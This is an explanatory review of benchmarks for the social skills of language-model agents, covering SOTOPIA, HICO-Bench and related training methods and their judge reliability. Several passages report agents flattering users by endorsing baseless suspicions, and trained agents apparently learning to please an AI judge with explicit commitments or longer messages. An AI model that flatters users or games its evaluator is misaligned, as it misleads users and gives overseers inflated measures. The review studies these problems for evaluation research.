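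*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* shows how a task can change when the characters will meet again. A character asks the same person to donate to one charity after another. Someone who gave the first time may refuse the next request, so the fundraiser has to remember what happened and find a new approach. In a single episode, the fundraiser could press hard for the first donation without affecting any later request.

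Researchers also tell models that these situations are artificial, so models don't need to detect it. The SOTOPIA-hard prompt in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) gives the model a character to play and an instruction to keep the conversation realistic. The prompt alone doesn't show how much knowing that a situation is artificial changes a model's behaviour, but a model that plays a ruthless seller on request may be quite honest when it sells something for a real user.

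How to fix an unrealistic feature depends on where it comes from. A better source item improves one scenario, a better rewriting prompt improves all the scenarios written with it, and a change to the protocol affects the whole benchmark. Researchers could test which changes are worth making by altering one feature at a time. For example, they could tell both characters that they will meet again tomorrow and leave everything else unchanged. If the models' ranking stayed the same, the lack of future contact between characters would matter less for comparing models than it seems to.

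### When a simplified scenario is enough

An unrealistic scenario can still be useful. Experiments often leave things out on purpose to make the effect of one thing easier to see. The characters and goals in the 2024 study were no more realistic than the rest of SOTOPIA, but by keeping them the same and changing who knew what, the study could show that private information made the tasks harder for the models it tested.

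A simplified scenario can isolate a skill if the skill works in much the same way outside the test. The search for a mutual friend is artificial, but it requires a model to choose useful questions without seeing what its partner knows. A support agent faces a similar problem when a customer can't remember an order number. Failing to ask useful questions in this search is therefore some evidence that the model could also struggle on a support call, but much weaker evidence about how it would comfort a friend.

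The argument fails if the simplification removes what makes the real task difficult, as when a simulated donor has no money to lose or a simulated camper can't get cold. It also fails if an agent can succeed in the test by doing something that wouldn't work in real life, as the stubborn CraigslistBargain bots did. Testing an agent with several different partners can reveal some of these tactics, but the partners may all have the same weakness.

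The writing study somewhat supports this distinction. In the test built from recorded conversations, the assistant trained with the model of real users had its largest advantage in creative writing, where it beat the one trained with a role-playing model by 12.9 percentage points. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that these tasks usually have a correct answer, so the result depends less on how the assistant deals with the user. Most social goals are closer to creative writing in this respect, so a realistic partner is more important for them.

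If an agent will mostly deal with other agents, a model is a more realistic test partner than a person. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), for example, describes research on which of five leading models does best when AI agents bargain with each other on people's behalf.

Scores with simulated partners could be too high and still put agents in the right order for dealing with people, as happened with the new ImageNet photographs. Neither customer-service study can show whether this is true, because each had people talk with only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated partners, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. People could play 20 or 30 SOTOPIA scenarios with several models whose benchmark scores clearly differ, and earn real money for reaching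 their own goals. If the order of the models changed, their scores with simulated partners would be a poor basis for choosing one to negotiate with people.

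## Whether a scenario's goals can be scored

Before researchers can pay people for reaching their goals in a scenario, they need a rule for deciding who has reached them. Some goals can be scored with arithmetic. A buyer who wants to pay $80 for a chair and pays $85 has missed the target by $5. Mia's goal of convincing William to share the blanket has no such rule. If he shares it for an hour, or hands it over with obvious resentment, reasonable people could disagree about whether she succeeded.

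Whether a program can score a scenario's goals depends largely on the dataset the scenario came from. The bargaining and search games have results that a program can compute, but items from Social IQa, Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank describe a situation or a norm and have no such result.

### What rewriting does to a computable result

Rewriting a bargaining game as a story can remove the players' private point values and the formal record of the deal, both of which a program needs to score the result. Suppose GPT-4 turns the books, hat and balls from Deal or No Deal into a box of belongings that two flatmates have to divide, and tells one of them to get the things they care about most, especially the books. Without the points, nobody can calculate whether one book and the hat is a good result, or whether a swap would have helped both flatmates. A scenario writer can avoid this by keeping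 the points in the private goals and asking both agents to enter the final split.

SOTOPIA's sales scenarios keep the original game's target prices but not its formal deal, so the judge has to find the price in the conversation and convert it into a goal score. If the chair's buyer wants to pay $80, the seller wants $90, and they settle on $85, the original game's formula gives each of them 0, the score for a price midway between the targets. SOTOPIA's instructions define little more than the ends of the scale, where 0 means minimal achievement of the goal and 10 means complete achievement. A judge could defend giving the buyer an 8, because $85 is only 6% above the target, or a 2, because the buyer didn't get the target price. The score can therefore be nearly as subjective as Mia's, even though the scenario has exact numbers.

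### SOTOPIA's judge and its agreement with people

To test whether GPT-4 could do the scoring, Zhou and colleagues gave it and human raters the same instructions for all seven scales. For the relationship score, for example, both had to describe the relationship before the conversation, analyse how it changed, consider any effect on the character's reputation and give a whole number from −5 to 5. Shared instructions make the two sets of scores comparable, although people and a model can still apply them differently.

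Two raters scored each of the 222 episodes, 42 of which had at least one human player. Zhou and colleagues had tested 235 crowd workers and accepted only 43, rejecting those whose ratings correlated poorly with the team's own. The human scores therefore partly reflect how the team understood the scales. Less carefully selected raters might have agreed less with each other and with GPT-4.

Even the selected raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.503 after the researchers merged each 11-point scale into five bands. This version of kappa assumes that two raters would pick the same band by chance one time in five, so the raters actually picked the same band about 60% of the time. The paper also reports 84.85% agreement between pairs of raters, but that figure probably counts near misses as agreement, because exact agreement at that level would give a kappa above 0.8.

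These are the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores:

| Scale | Range | When models played | When people played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
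| Secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | Not reported |

The goal score is clearly the most reliable of the seven. The low correlation for secrets may partly be due to a lack of variation. The four tested models averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on secrets, so nearly every episode must have scored 0, and a few leaks could determine the correlation. But those averages came from GPT-4, which often scored secrets and social rules higher than the human raters did and probably missed some leaks.

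A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores and still be too high. Suppose people give three episodes goal scores of 3, 5 and 7, and a judge gives them 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1 because the judge's score rises by half a point for every point the human score rises. Yet the judge adds three points to the worst episode and only one to the best, which halves the gap between them. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human average in SOTOPIA, it was more likely to score too high than too low.

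A generous judge does little harm to a ranking if it raises every model's score equally. The generosity matters more when someone interprets the score itself, for instance by treating 8 or more as a success. It can also change the ranking if the judge is especially generous to one style of conversation, such as long and polite exchanges. A single correlation over all the episodes can't rule this out.

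### Newer judges

The judge models have changed since 2023, but researchers still use the original instructions. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (November 2026), for example, uses them.

In their work on communication efficiency, Gong and colleagues had three recent models judge the same saved SOTOPIA conversations from four agents based on one small model.

| Agent | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 |
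|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 3.08 | 4.24 |
| Told to be concise | 4.69 | 3.34 | 4.40 |
| Trained with a standard method | 4.96 | 3.64 | 4.77 |
| Trained with Gong and colleagues' method | 5.61 | 4.19 | 5.25 |

All three judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Kimi gave the best agent an average goal score 1.42 points lower than DeepSeek did. That gap is larger than the gap between the best agent and the untrained one under any single judge. Goal scores from papers that use different judges are therefore not comparable, even if the tests are otherwise identical.

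The judges agreed less on the 70 hard tasks. All three still put the best agent first, but GLM ranked the untrained agent second while the other two ranked it last. Gong and colleagues point out that agreement among the judges doesn't show that people would agree with them, since all three models could share a bias, for example towards conversations that end politely.

Giving the judge a narrower question may help more than using a newer model. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) test language models as mediators and argue that earlier tests added noise by scoring every turn against every topic in dispute. If two neighbours are arguing about a fence and about loud music, a remark about the music is not evidence of progress on the fence. Their judge therefore scores each topic only on the turns that advance it. The best of the eight models tested as mediators closed only about a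 third of the gap in consensus that remained without a mediator.

### HICO-Bench

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes results computable again for SOTOPIA's everyday situations. Its benchmark, HICO-Bench, adapts them into 180 scenarios in which two people have to coordinate. Each scenario has two versions that share a public description but differ in one private fact, chosen so that no plan is correct in both.

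In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Both know that Maya is due to present and that Leo may replace her only if she can't attend. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants. In one version she can attend, so she should present and Leo should review her budget slide. In the other she can't, so Leo should present. If Leo immediately says he'll take over, he sounds supportive in both versions but is wrong in the first.

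After the conversation, Maya and Leo separately fill in a form that states who will present and what Leo will do. A program then checks three things:

- The two forms match.
- They give the right kind of outcome, which can be an agreement, a refusal because no plan would suit both people, or a referral to someone with the authority to decide.
- The details satisfy both people's private conditions.

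The program accepts any plan that meets the conditions, so two people who are both free at three and at four can choose either time. An agent that settles on the same plan in both versions will fail at least one.

Agents can submit correct forms after a flawed conversation. In one scenario, Finley and Harper want to use the same table, and the times they give are four minutes apart. One agent wrongly told the other that the times overlapped, and the other accepted this, but both still submitted a workable plan. A judge model therefore checks the conversation and the forms for uncorrected factual errors, repetition without progress, forms that contradict what the characters agreed, and fragments of the form's code in the dialogue. A conversation that passes both the program's check and the judge's is a "verified success".

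The scenarios come in six equal groups:

| Group | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a resource | Neighbours split a $240 bill for a fence | The shares add up and respect both people's limits |
| Authorisation | A client asks a consultant for an extra hour | Any approval is within the consultant's authority |
| Agreeing on a quantity | A buyer and seller settle on a number of apple crates | The number is in both people's acceptable range |
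| Finding a shared time | Studio partners plan a 20-minute celebration | Both are free for long enough |
| Sharing equipment | Two photographers each need a tripod for ten minutes | The bookings fit both schedules and don't overlap |
| Consent to a set of items | Two people choose which topics about their beliefs to discuss | The list is complete and both people permit every topic on it |

The authorisation scenarios limit what one person has the power to grant, which SOTOPIA's scenarios mostly don't. In one, the consultant Blair may approve up to two extra hours in the first version and none in the second. Blair can please the client in both by saying yes, but in the second version that would mean claiming authority Blair doesn't have, so Blair should refer the request to the agency's lead.

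### Why high goal scores and failed plans go together

Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 60 of the scenarios. With two versions and two roles, this made 240 tasks per model. They also had Qwen3.8-Max rate every conversation on SOTOPIA's seven scales. Of the 2,806 conversations with a goal score of at least 8, 1,010 (36%) were not verified successes. Six of the thirteen models illustrate the range:

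| Model | Average goal score | Passed the program's check | Verified success | Failures among conversations with a goal score of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 20.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 52.1% | 46.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 80.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 82.5% | 16.7% |

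Even without Qwen3-8B, which is much weaker than the other models, 34% of the highly rated conversations fail. The other twelve models have average goal scores between 9.12 and 9.75, and by that measure alone they would all appear to have nearly solved the benchmark, but their verified success rates range from 50.4% to 82.5%.

Goal scores still partly indicate which models are better. Among those twelve models, the rank correlation between goal score and verified success is about 0.72. Kang and colleagues show that the two measures can disagree by comparing GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are the two largest exceptions to this correlation. Luna has the higher goal score (9.61 against 9.54) but far lower verified success (52% against 83%).

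More than half of that 30-point gap comes from the judge rather than the program. Luna's plans passed the program's check 13 points less often than Gemini's. The other 17 points come from plans that passed the check but that the judge rejected, which happened in 21.7% of Luna's tasks and only 4.6% of Gemini's. On average across all thirteen models, 29% of tasks failed the program's check and another 11% passed it but failed the judge's. A program can therefore detect most of the failures, but Luna's unusually low result depends heavily on the judge, which is itself a model.

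The model-judged part of the score also depends on which model is the judge. When Kimi-K3 rechecked 240 conversations, it agreed with Qwen3.8-Max on 90% of them. Kimi accepted all 24 of the conversations they disagreed on, which raised the pass rate from 30% to 40%. Two human experts reviewed 48 conversations and agreed with the program every time, but with Qwen's judgments only 82% of the time. The program's part of the score is therefore much better supported, though this review was small and covered only conversations by one small model before and after training.

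The goal score measures whether one person achieved their goal, while verified success requires a plan that works for both people, so a high goal score can be correct even when the plan fails. If one neighbour talks the other into paying more for the fence than the other can afford, the plan fails, but the first neighbour may still deserve a high goal score. The 36% shows that goal scores can't replace a check of the plan, but it isn't the judge's error rate.

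The scores may also depend on the partner. Every model talked to Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the thirteen, which may have accepted bad plans or introduced errors that the tested model failed to correct. Gemini's 82.5% shows that a good model can usually succeed with this partner, but the ranking might differ with a more capable model or a person as the partner.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the scenario text gave away the answer, as it often did in AgentSense. They tested Qwen3-8B on 12 other scenarios with and without a conversation, and with the private facts either hidden or revealed. These are the shares of plans that passed the program's check:

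| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts hidden | 10.4% | 60.4% |
| Private facts revealed | 41.7% | 72.9% |

The model rarely found a workable plan when it could neither talk nor see the private facts, so the text revealed little about the solution. But even when it could talk and see all the facts, it failed more than a quarter of the time. Those failures can't come from not knowing what the partner needed. A model that understands its partner perfectly may still miscalculate whether two bookings overlap, which lowers its HICO-Bench score. So, at least for a small model, the benchmark partly measures ordinary reasoning.

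### Hidden motives with known answers

A scenario that doesn't end in a plan can also have a checkable answer. In AgentSense, for example, Mou and colleagues asked agents questions about private facts. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, published in November 2026, applies a similar idea to people's motives.

In Google's simulation, the researchers give one character a hidden motive and let it interact with several others, including one who represents the user. The user's character then describes what happened to an AI assistant, which has to work out the first character's motive. For instance, an employee might complain that a colleague is always finding fault with their work, when the colleague is trying to help. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the motive.

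The assistant hears only one side of the story, as real assistants usually do when people ask about a quarrel. The researchers can also change the user's personality, for example by making the employee more insecure, to see how a biased account affects the answer. *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the results for 12 models. The models were clearly less accurate when they relied on the user's account than when they could observe the events directly, and a biased account lowered their accuracy further. In some cases, they endorsed baseless suspicions. Letting them ask questions over several turns didn't always help, because they tended to stick to their first guess.

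The comparison with direct observation matters for validity because a simulated colleague might act out a helpful motive so badly that anyone would take it for hostility, making the official answer impossible to infer. Higher accuracy with direct observation shows that the events contain at least some evidence of the motive. However, the test does not score the assistant's advice. An assistant that recognises the colleague's good intentions could still tell the employee to send an angry email.

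Judging an agent by reading its conversation can't replace checking it against a known answer. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tests agents in negotiations where both the partner's hidden state and the best outcome have exact answers. The agents spoke fluently but failed to recover the hidden states. A judge who sees only the text can't tell whether an agent understands its partner or merely sounds as if it does, because both can produce the same text.

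### How good a successful outcome is

HICO-Bench scores each plan as a pass or a fail. If a neighbour can afford at most $150 of a $240 fence bill, paying $150 counts as much as paying $100, as long as the other neighbour can afford the rest. This can test whether two people can find a workable plan, but not whether either of them is a skilled negotiator.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that arrange meetings and buy products for a user. The agents usually complete the task but accept inconvenient times or poor deals. The benchmark scores how much value the agent obtained for the user and, separately, how its process compares with that of a competent decision-maker. Scoring the process separately is useful because an agent might get a good price only because the seller was desperate.

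Gong and colleagues also count the turns in the conversation and the tokens (words or parts of words) the tested agent used. A program can count both exactly, but a judge model still scores the goal, so their method changes what researchers report about a success without changing how success is defined.

The additional figures affect which agent looks best. On the full set of SOTOPIA tasks, the trained agent had a somewhat higher goal score than its strongest rival and used far fewer tokens per conversation (281 against 436). But the rival had a higher relationship score (1.49 against 0.82) and a slightly higher average over all seven scales (2.79 against 2.71). Someone who wants a dresser at a good price might choose the trained agent, while someone who has to share a flat with the other person afterwards might prefer the rival. Low token use alone is a poor sign of success, since an agent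 that was only told to be concise used 235 tokens but had a goal score of 4.69.

### What checkable goals leave out

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that HICO-Bench doesn't cover emotional support or relationships without a definite final outcome. No program can determine from a form whether a grieving friend felt comforted or an apology was sincere. If researchers include only scenarios that a program can score, their benchmarks will contain many scenarios about meetings and bills and few about apologies, however varied the original situations were.

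The same thing can happen within a scenario. The studio partners in HICO-Bench are planning a celebration, but the program checks only whether both are free for 20 minutes, not whether either wants to celebrate. The blanket scenario could be made checkable in a similar way. A writer could state privately that Mia needs the blanket for at least three hours and William for at least four, and have them divide an eight-hour night. A program could then score the result exactly, but Mia would no longer have to persuade someone who is uncomfortable lying close to her.

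An apology is harder to turn into a goal that can be scored. A program could check whether the agent said sorry, but "I'm sorry you feel that way" would pass. A writer could instead give the other character a hidden condition for forgiveness, for example that the agent must name what it did wrong and offer to put it right. That condition could be checked, but the score would reflect only that writer's view of what earns forgiveness.

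Trust is more promising, because people act on it. After the conversation, the partner could decide how much money to lend the agent, and a program could record the amount. This would resemble the private donations in Persuasion for Good. If the partners were human and the money were real, the amount would be good evidence of trust, although some people might lend out of politeness or pity.

Whether a conversation comforted someone probably has to remain a matter of judgment, but the person who came to it upset could make that judgment instead of an outsider reading a transcript. CaSiNo's players similarly rated their own satisfaction. If a model plays the upset person, its answer is just another model's judgment, and researchers would have to compare such answers with those of real people before relying on them.

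## Prior exposure to the sources and training on similar scenarios

Even a correctly scored success is weak evidence of social skill if the model could predict from its training how the conversation was likely to go. Its training data may have included a source item, such as the Social IQa question about Alex's spilled food, or finished scenarios, since SOTOPIA's are public. Researchers may also have trained the model on new scenarios that GPT-4 wrote from the same datasets with nearly the same prompt.

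A model probably gains least from remembering a source item. Knowing that "mop up" is the marked answer hardly helps it play a character who wants a flatmate to clean the floor. A model that has read the finished blanket scenario has a clearer advantage, because the published version states both private goals, so when it plays Mia it may already know that William means to keep the blanket. Training on hundreds of similar scenarios doesn't reveal these goals, but it can teach a model what usually works.

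### What a model can learn without an answer key

A model cannot memorise the right replies to a character like William, but it can learn the regularities of scenarios that follow one template. GPT-4 was prompted for one disagreement that the characters would settle together, so a polite compromise on that point will often be available. In MutualFriends, exactly one friend is on both lists, so a player never has to consider that there might be none.

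In the CraigslistBargain sales, the buyer's target is always 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. If a buyer offers $60 for a bicycle listed at $100, a seller who has learned these percentages can rule out a target of $50 and hold out for at least $70. That would look like shrewd bargaining, but it wouldn't work on a real buyer, whose limit could be $61.

### Testing for memory of the source datasets

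In the 2021 study of commonsense tests, the model scored close to chance on Social IQa when given only the answer options. It had probably not memorised the questions, or it would have chosen the correct answers more often. AgentSense's leakage tests concern film scripts. Neither result shows what current models have memorised from Social IQa, Deal or No Deal or CraigslistBargain.

A direct test of memorisation would give a model the context and question from a Social IQa item and ask for the three answer options word for word. For a negotiation dataset, it would give the first few messages of a recorded conversation and ask for the next one. Some correct completions would be lucky guesses, especially for messages as short as "i want the ball and 2 books". Researchers would therefore need to compare the results with those for new, unpublished items that workers had written to the same instructions.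 If the model completed the old items much more often than the new ones, it would have memorised some of the old ones.

That still wouldn't show that memory raises scores in conversation. Researchers could test this by having one writer make scenarios from both the old and the new items, then comparing a model's goal scores on the two sets. The same approach works for finished scenarios. A model whose training ended before SOTOPIA appeared in October 2023 can't have seen its scenarios, so any difference between its scores on the original 90 and on a fresh 90 must come from difficulty or chance. If newer models' scores dropped much more than that model's on the fresh set, the newer models had probably benefited from exposure.

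### Changing the payoffs of a familiar experiment

Another approach is to keep a familiar situation but make the familiar behaviour a mistake. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with classic experiments on human behaviour, such as the ultimatum game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The study used twelve open models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and 9,115 runs.

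In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about points should accept any offer. But people often refuse offers below about a third of the points. In an altered version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points. A responder who cares only about points will then refuse an offer of 37, while one who repeats the usual human behaviour will accept it.

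At first, copies of the same model played both roles. Most models never offered between 30 and 40 points, where the two explanations predict different choices. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each, in both the ordinary and the altered game.

| What happened to the highest offer the model would refuse | Models |
|---|---|
| It was where the new payoffs put it | 1 |
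| It moved in the right direction, but not to the right place | 2 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It didn't move | 3 |
| It appeared only in the altered game, near the usual human value | 1 |
| The model had no clear limit in the altered game | 3 |

Only R1-Distill followed the payoffs, and it was the only one of the twelve models trained to reason before answering. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. This is a bad choice, but it also differs from the familiar human one, so failing to follow the payoffs is not in itself evidence of memory.

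Qwen3-32B was the model with the human-like limit, refusing offers up to 30 but accepting 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf takes this as a clear case of a memorised limit. But the model had no such limit in the ordinary game, where a memory of the human results should be easiest to see. A model that compared the payoffs carelessly might also make mistakes only when they were close. Changing the payment for a refusal to 20 or 60 points would help to distinguish these explanations, because a memorised limit would stay near a third instead of moving with the payment.

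The same model's play in the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence that it follows a familiar script. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and people often defect in the last round because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always had the higher payoff. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of final rounds.

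On the whole, though, the models did not reproduce the published human results. In one of the games, four players decide each round how much to put into a shared fund. People start by giving about half their points, then give less and less. Eight of eleven models came close to the human level in the first round, but none did in the last, and only one clearly reduced its contributions. Whether a model could name an experiment from its instructions also didn't predict how it would behave in it. A model that has read about an experiment therefore won't necessarily reproduce the result. These are small models, however, so the study can't show how larger commercial ones would behave.

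In the same study, just listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. When researchers reword a scenario to test for memory, a lower score could therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than from lost familiarity. They need several harmless rewordings for comparison.

Social scenarios could use the same method. HICO-Bench's paired versions, which differ in one private fact, already come close to it. In the blanket scenario, a writer could give William a fever and Mia the goal of making sure he keeps the blanket. An agent playing Mia that still asked for half would be following the usual story instead of its goal.

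### SOTOPIA-π

Researchers have also deliberately trained models on scenarios like SOTOPIA's. The first prominent attempt was *SOTOPIA-π*, which trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to try to match GPT-4 at reaching social goals.

The team drew 510 items that SOTOPIA hadn't used, 170 each from Social Chemistry 101, Social IQa and NormBank. GPT-4 Turbo turned them into 462 tasks, and some items failed, probably because they were too vague. The team dropped Deal or No Deal because its items were too similar. It also lists Persuasion for Good and MindCraft, a dataset of cooperation in the game Minecraft, among SOTOPIA's original sources, but SOTOPIA's own list has CraigslistBargain and MutualFriends instead, so it is uncertain which datasets SOTOPIA used.

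One item, "Being mad at my friend", became a scenario about two friends after a false accusation. The first friend wants to apologise, and the second friend's goal is to understand the second friend's feelings and give them space, so GPT-4 seems to have confused the two characters. The paper includes this scenario as an example, and nobody filtered out such mistakes before training.

Each round of training used 100 tasks and ten conversations per task. In behaviour cloning, Mistral learned to imitate conversations between two GPT-4 agents, mostly those GPT-4 had rated highly for reaching goals. In self-reinforcement, it learned from the best-rated fifth of its own conversations on each task. The team made sure no exact task appeared in both training and testing, but it reused SOTOPIA's 40 characters.

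For the final test, each model talked to GPT-3.5 in 28 conversations from the 14 hard scenarios. GPT-4 and people both scored the results:

| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people | Gap | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
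| Both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

In GPT-4's ratings, the trained model improved by 2.46 points and scored almost as high as the GPT-4 agent. In human ratings, it improved by 1.40 points and was still nearly a full point behind. However, the human ratings are imprecise because they cover only 28 conversations. Neither the improvement over the untrained model (p = 0.059) nor the remaining gap to GPT-4 (p = 0.21) was statistically significant.

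The gap probably grew because training favoured conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly, so the model learned from both the good ones and the ones GPT-4 had overrated. A general preference for GPT-4's style can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for GPT-4's own agent was only 0.64.

Training the model helped its partner, GPT-3.5, more than it helped the model itself. Human raters gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model and 5.55 when it talked to the fully trained one. *SOTOPIA-π* suggests that the characters had become more likely to reach an agreement that suited both. The model may also have learned to give in, much as GPT-3.5 came to accept nearly every deal after training on scripted conversations. Either habit would help in scenarios where the characters have a single disagreement to settle.

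### Sotopia-RL

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) later reused 100 SOTOPIA-π scenarios with a different training method. GPT-4o generated conversations for these scenarios, then read each finished conversation and estimated how much every message had contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to learning something new. The researchers trained a reward model on these estimates and used it to score Qwen2.5-7B's new messages during training.

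They tested the result on SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios and the 14 hard ones. On the hard ones, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model had an average goal score of 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. But human ratings of 28 conversations per method again gave a more modest picture:

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
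| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

The full reward raised the score given by the GPT-4o judge by 0.60 over the goal-only version, but raised the score given by people by only 0.09. The judge's scores for the full method correlated well with people's (0.87), but that correlation could be high even if the judge overrated everything.

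Yu and colleagues argue that their model learned real social skills rather than a way to score well with one partner or judge. In support, they replaced the partner and the judge in turn. The improvement over behaviour cloning was between 0.86 and 1.49 points with all five judges, so it doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's scoring. The improvement depended much more on the partner. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o, whose conversations had supplied the training data, 0.38 with DeepSeek-v3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of what the model learned may therefore work mainly with partners that talk like GPT-4o.

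Its messages also became longer, averaging 77 words compared with 37 after behaviour cloning, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns. Yu and colleagues present this as a sign of richer engagement, but the longer messages are also less like human conversation, since people who played SOTOPIA's hard tasks used about 17 words per turn.

### Tests on scenarios from another source

Many later methods build on the same material. *SAVOIR* (2026) describes a line of them running from SOTOPIA-π through Sotopia-RL to its own method, which assigns credit to individual messages. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a single model by having it play every participant, starting from SOTOPIA conversations cut to their first two rounds or fewer. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* takes all its training conversations from SOTOPIA-π and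 tests on SOTOPIA. The two sets of scenarios are entirely separate, which rules out memorisation, but they come from overlapping datasets and similar prompts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, went further. They trained four small models on SOTOPIA-π scenarios and tested them on 259 others from the same set, on SOTOPIA and on the script-based AgentSense. Each model talked to four partners, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5.5. These are the average gains in goal achievement, in percentage points, with SOTOPIA's 10-point scores multiplied by ten:

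| Model | New SOTOPIA-π scenarios | SOTOPIA | AgentSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.8 | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Average | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

The average gain was almost as large on the film scenarios as on those that resembled the training set, which is good evidence that the models learned more than how to handle scenarios built in one way. Gemma, the weakest model at the start, accounts for more than half of that average, and without it the gain on AgentSense is 5.6 points. Llama had little room to improve there because it already reached 86.0% of its goals before training. Gains from other training methods also carried over to AgentSense. When Wang and colleagues applied Sotopia-RL's method to Qwen2.5-7B, the model gained 6.3 points on new SOTOPIA-π scenarios and 5.7 on AgentSense.

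But changing the source doesn't remove every kind of familiarity. The models had trained against the same four partners they met in the tests. They may also have learned that the judge counts explicit evidence, such as a clear yes or a firm commitment, as success. In one scenario, Ethan wants to speed up Benjamin's slow play in a board game. The untrained model, playing Ethan, mostly agreed politely until Benjamin proposed a one-minute limit, and it scored 0. The trained model suggested a timer, Benjamin proposed ninety seconds, and it scored 1. Ethan took more initiative in the second conversation, but he arguably got what he wanted in both.

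On 100 conversations, the judge's goal scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores. This supports the judge in general, but it doesn't show whether human scores would have risen as much after training. Collecting separate human scores for the untrained and trained models would show this, as it did for SOTOPIA-π.

### Why a split by source is a stronger test

In a split by scenario, a model might train on a dispute about a blender at 5am and be tested on one about a cigar in a limousine. The topics differ, but GPT-4 wrote both scenarios from the same kind of norm, each with one disagreement and characters from the same cast, so a model can do well on the second by repeating what worked on the first. In a split by source, it might train on disputes like these and be tested on film scenes or second-hand sales, where habits that depend on how the disputes were written are less likely to help.

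Using different datasets for training and testing matters less than what else differs between them. Training on Social IQa and testing on Social Chemistry would be a weak split, because the two share source material and the same prompt would turn both into similar disputes. A stronger split would also change the writer, the characters, the partner and the judge. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) has some of the material for this, including a new training set of negotiations with restaurants and home contractors, and benchmarks such as AgentSense and SOTOPIA-TOM.

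SOTOPIA-π drew its training topics from three datasets that also supplied 50 of SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios. The other 40 came from the bargaining and search games. Because SOTOPIA records each scenario's source, researchers could use SOTOPIA-π's existing results to compare the gains on the two groups. A much smaller gain on the 40 would suggest that the training was narrow, although those scenarios also differ in structure and may be harder to improve on.

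A new experiment could measure the benefit of a familiar source more directly. Researchers would train one copy of a model on 300 everyday disputes and another on 150 disputes and 150 sales, then test both on new sales. If the second copy did better, it might have learned how to bargain, or it might have learned the three percentages used to set the buyers' targets. To find out which, the researchers could use other percentages, such as 61% or 83%, in some of the test sales. If the advantage disappeared in those sales, it would have come from familiarity with the dataset.
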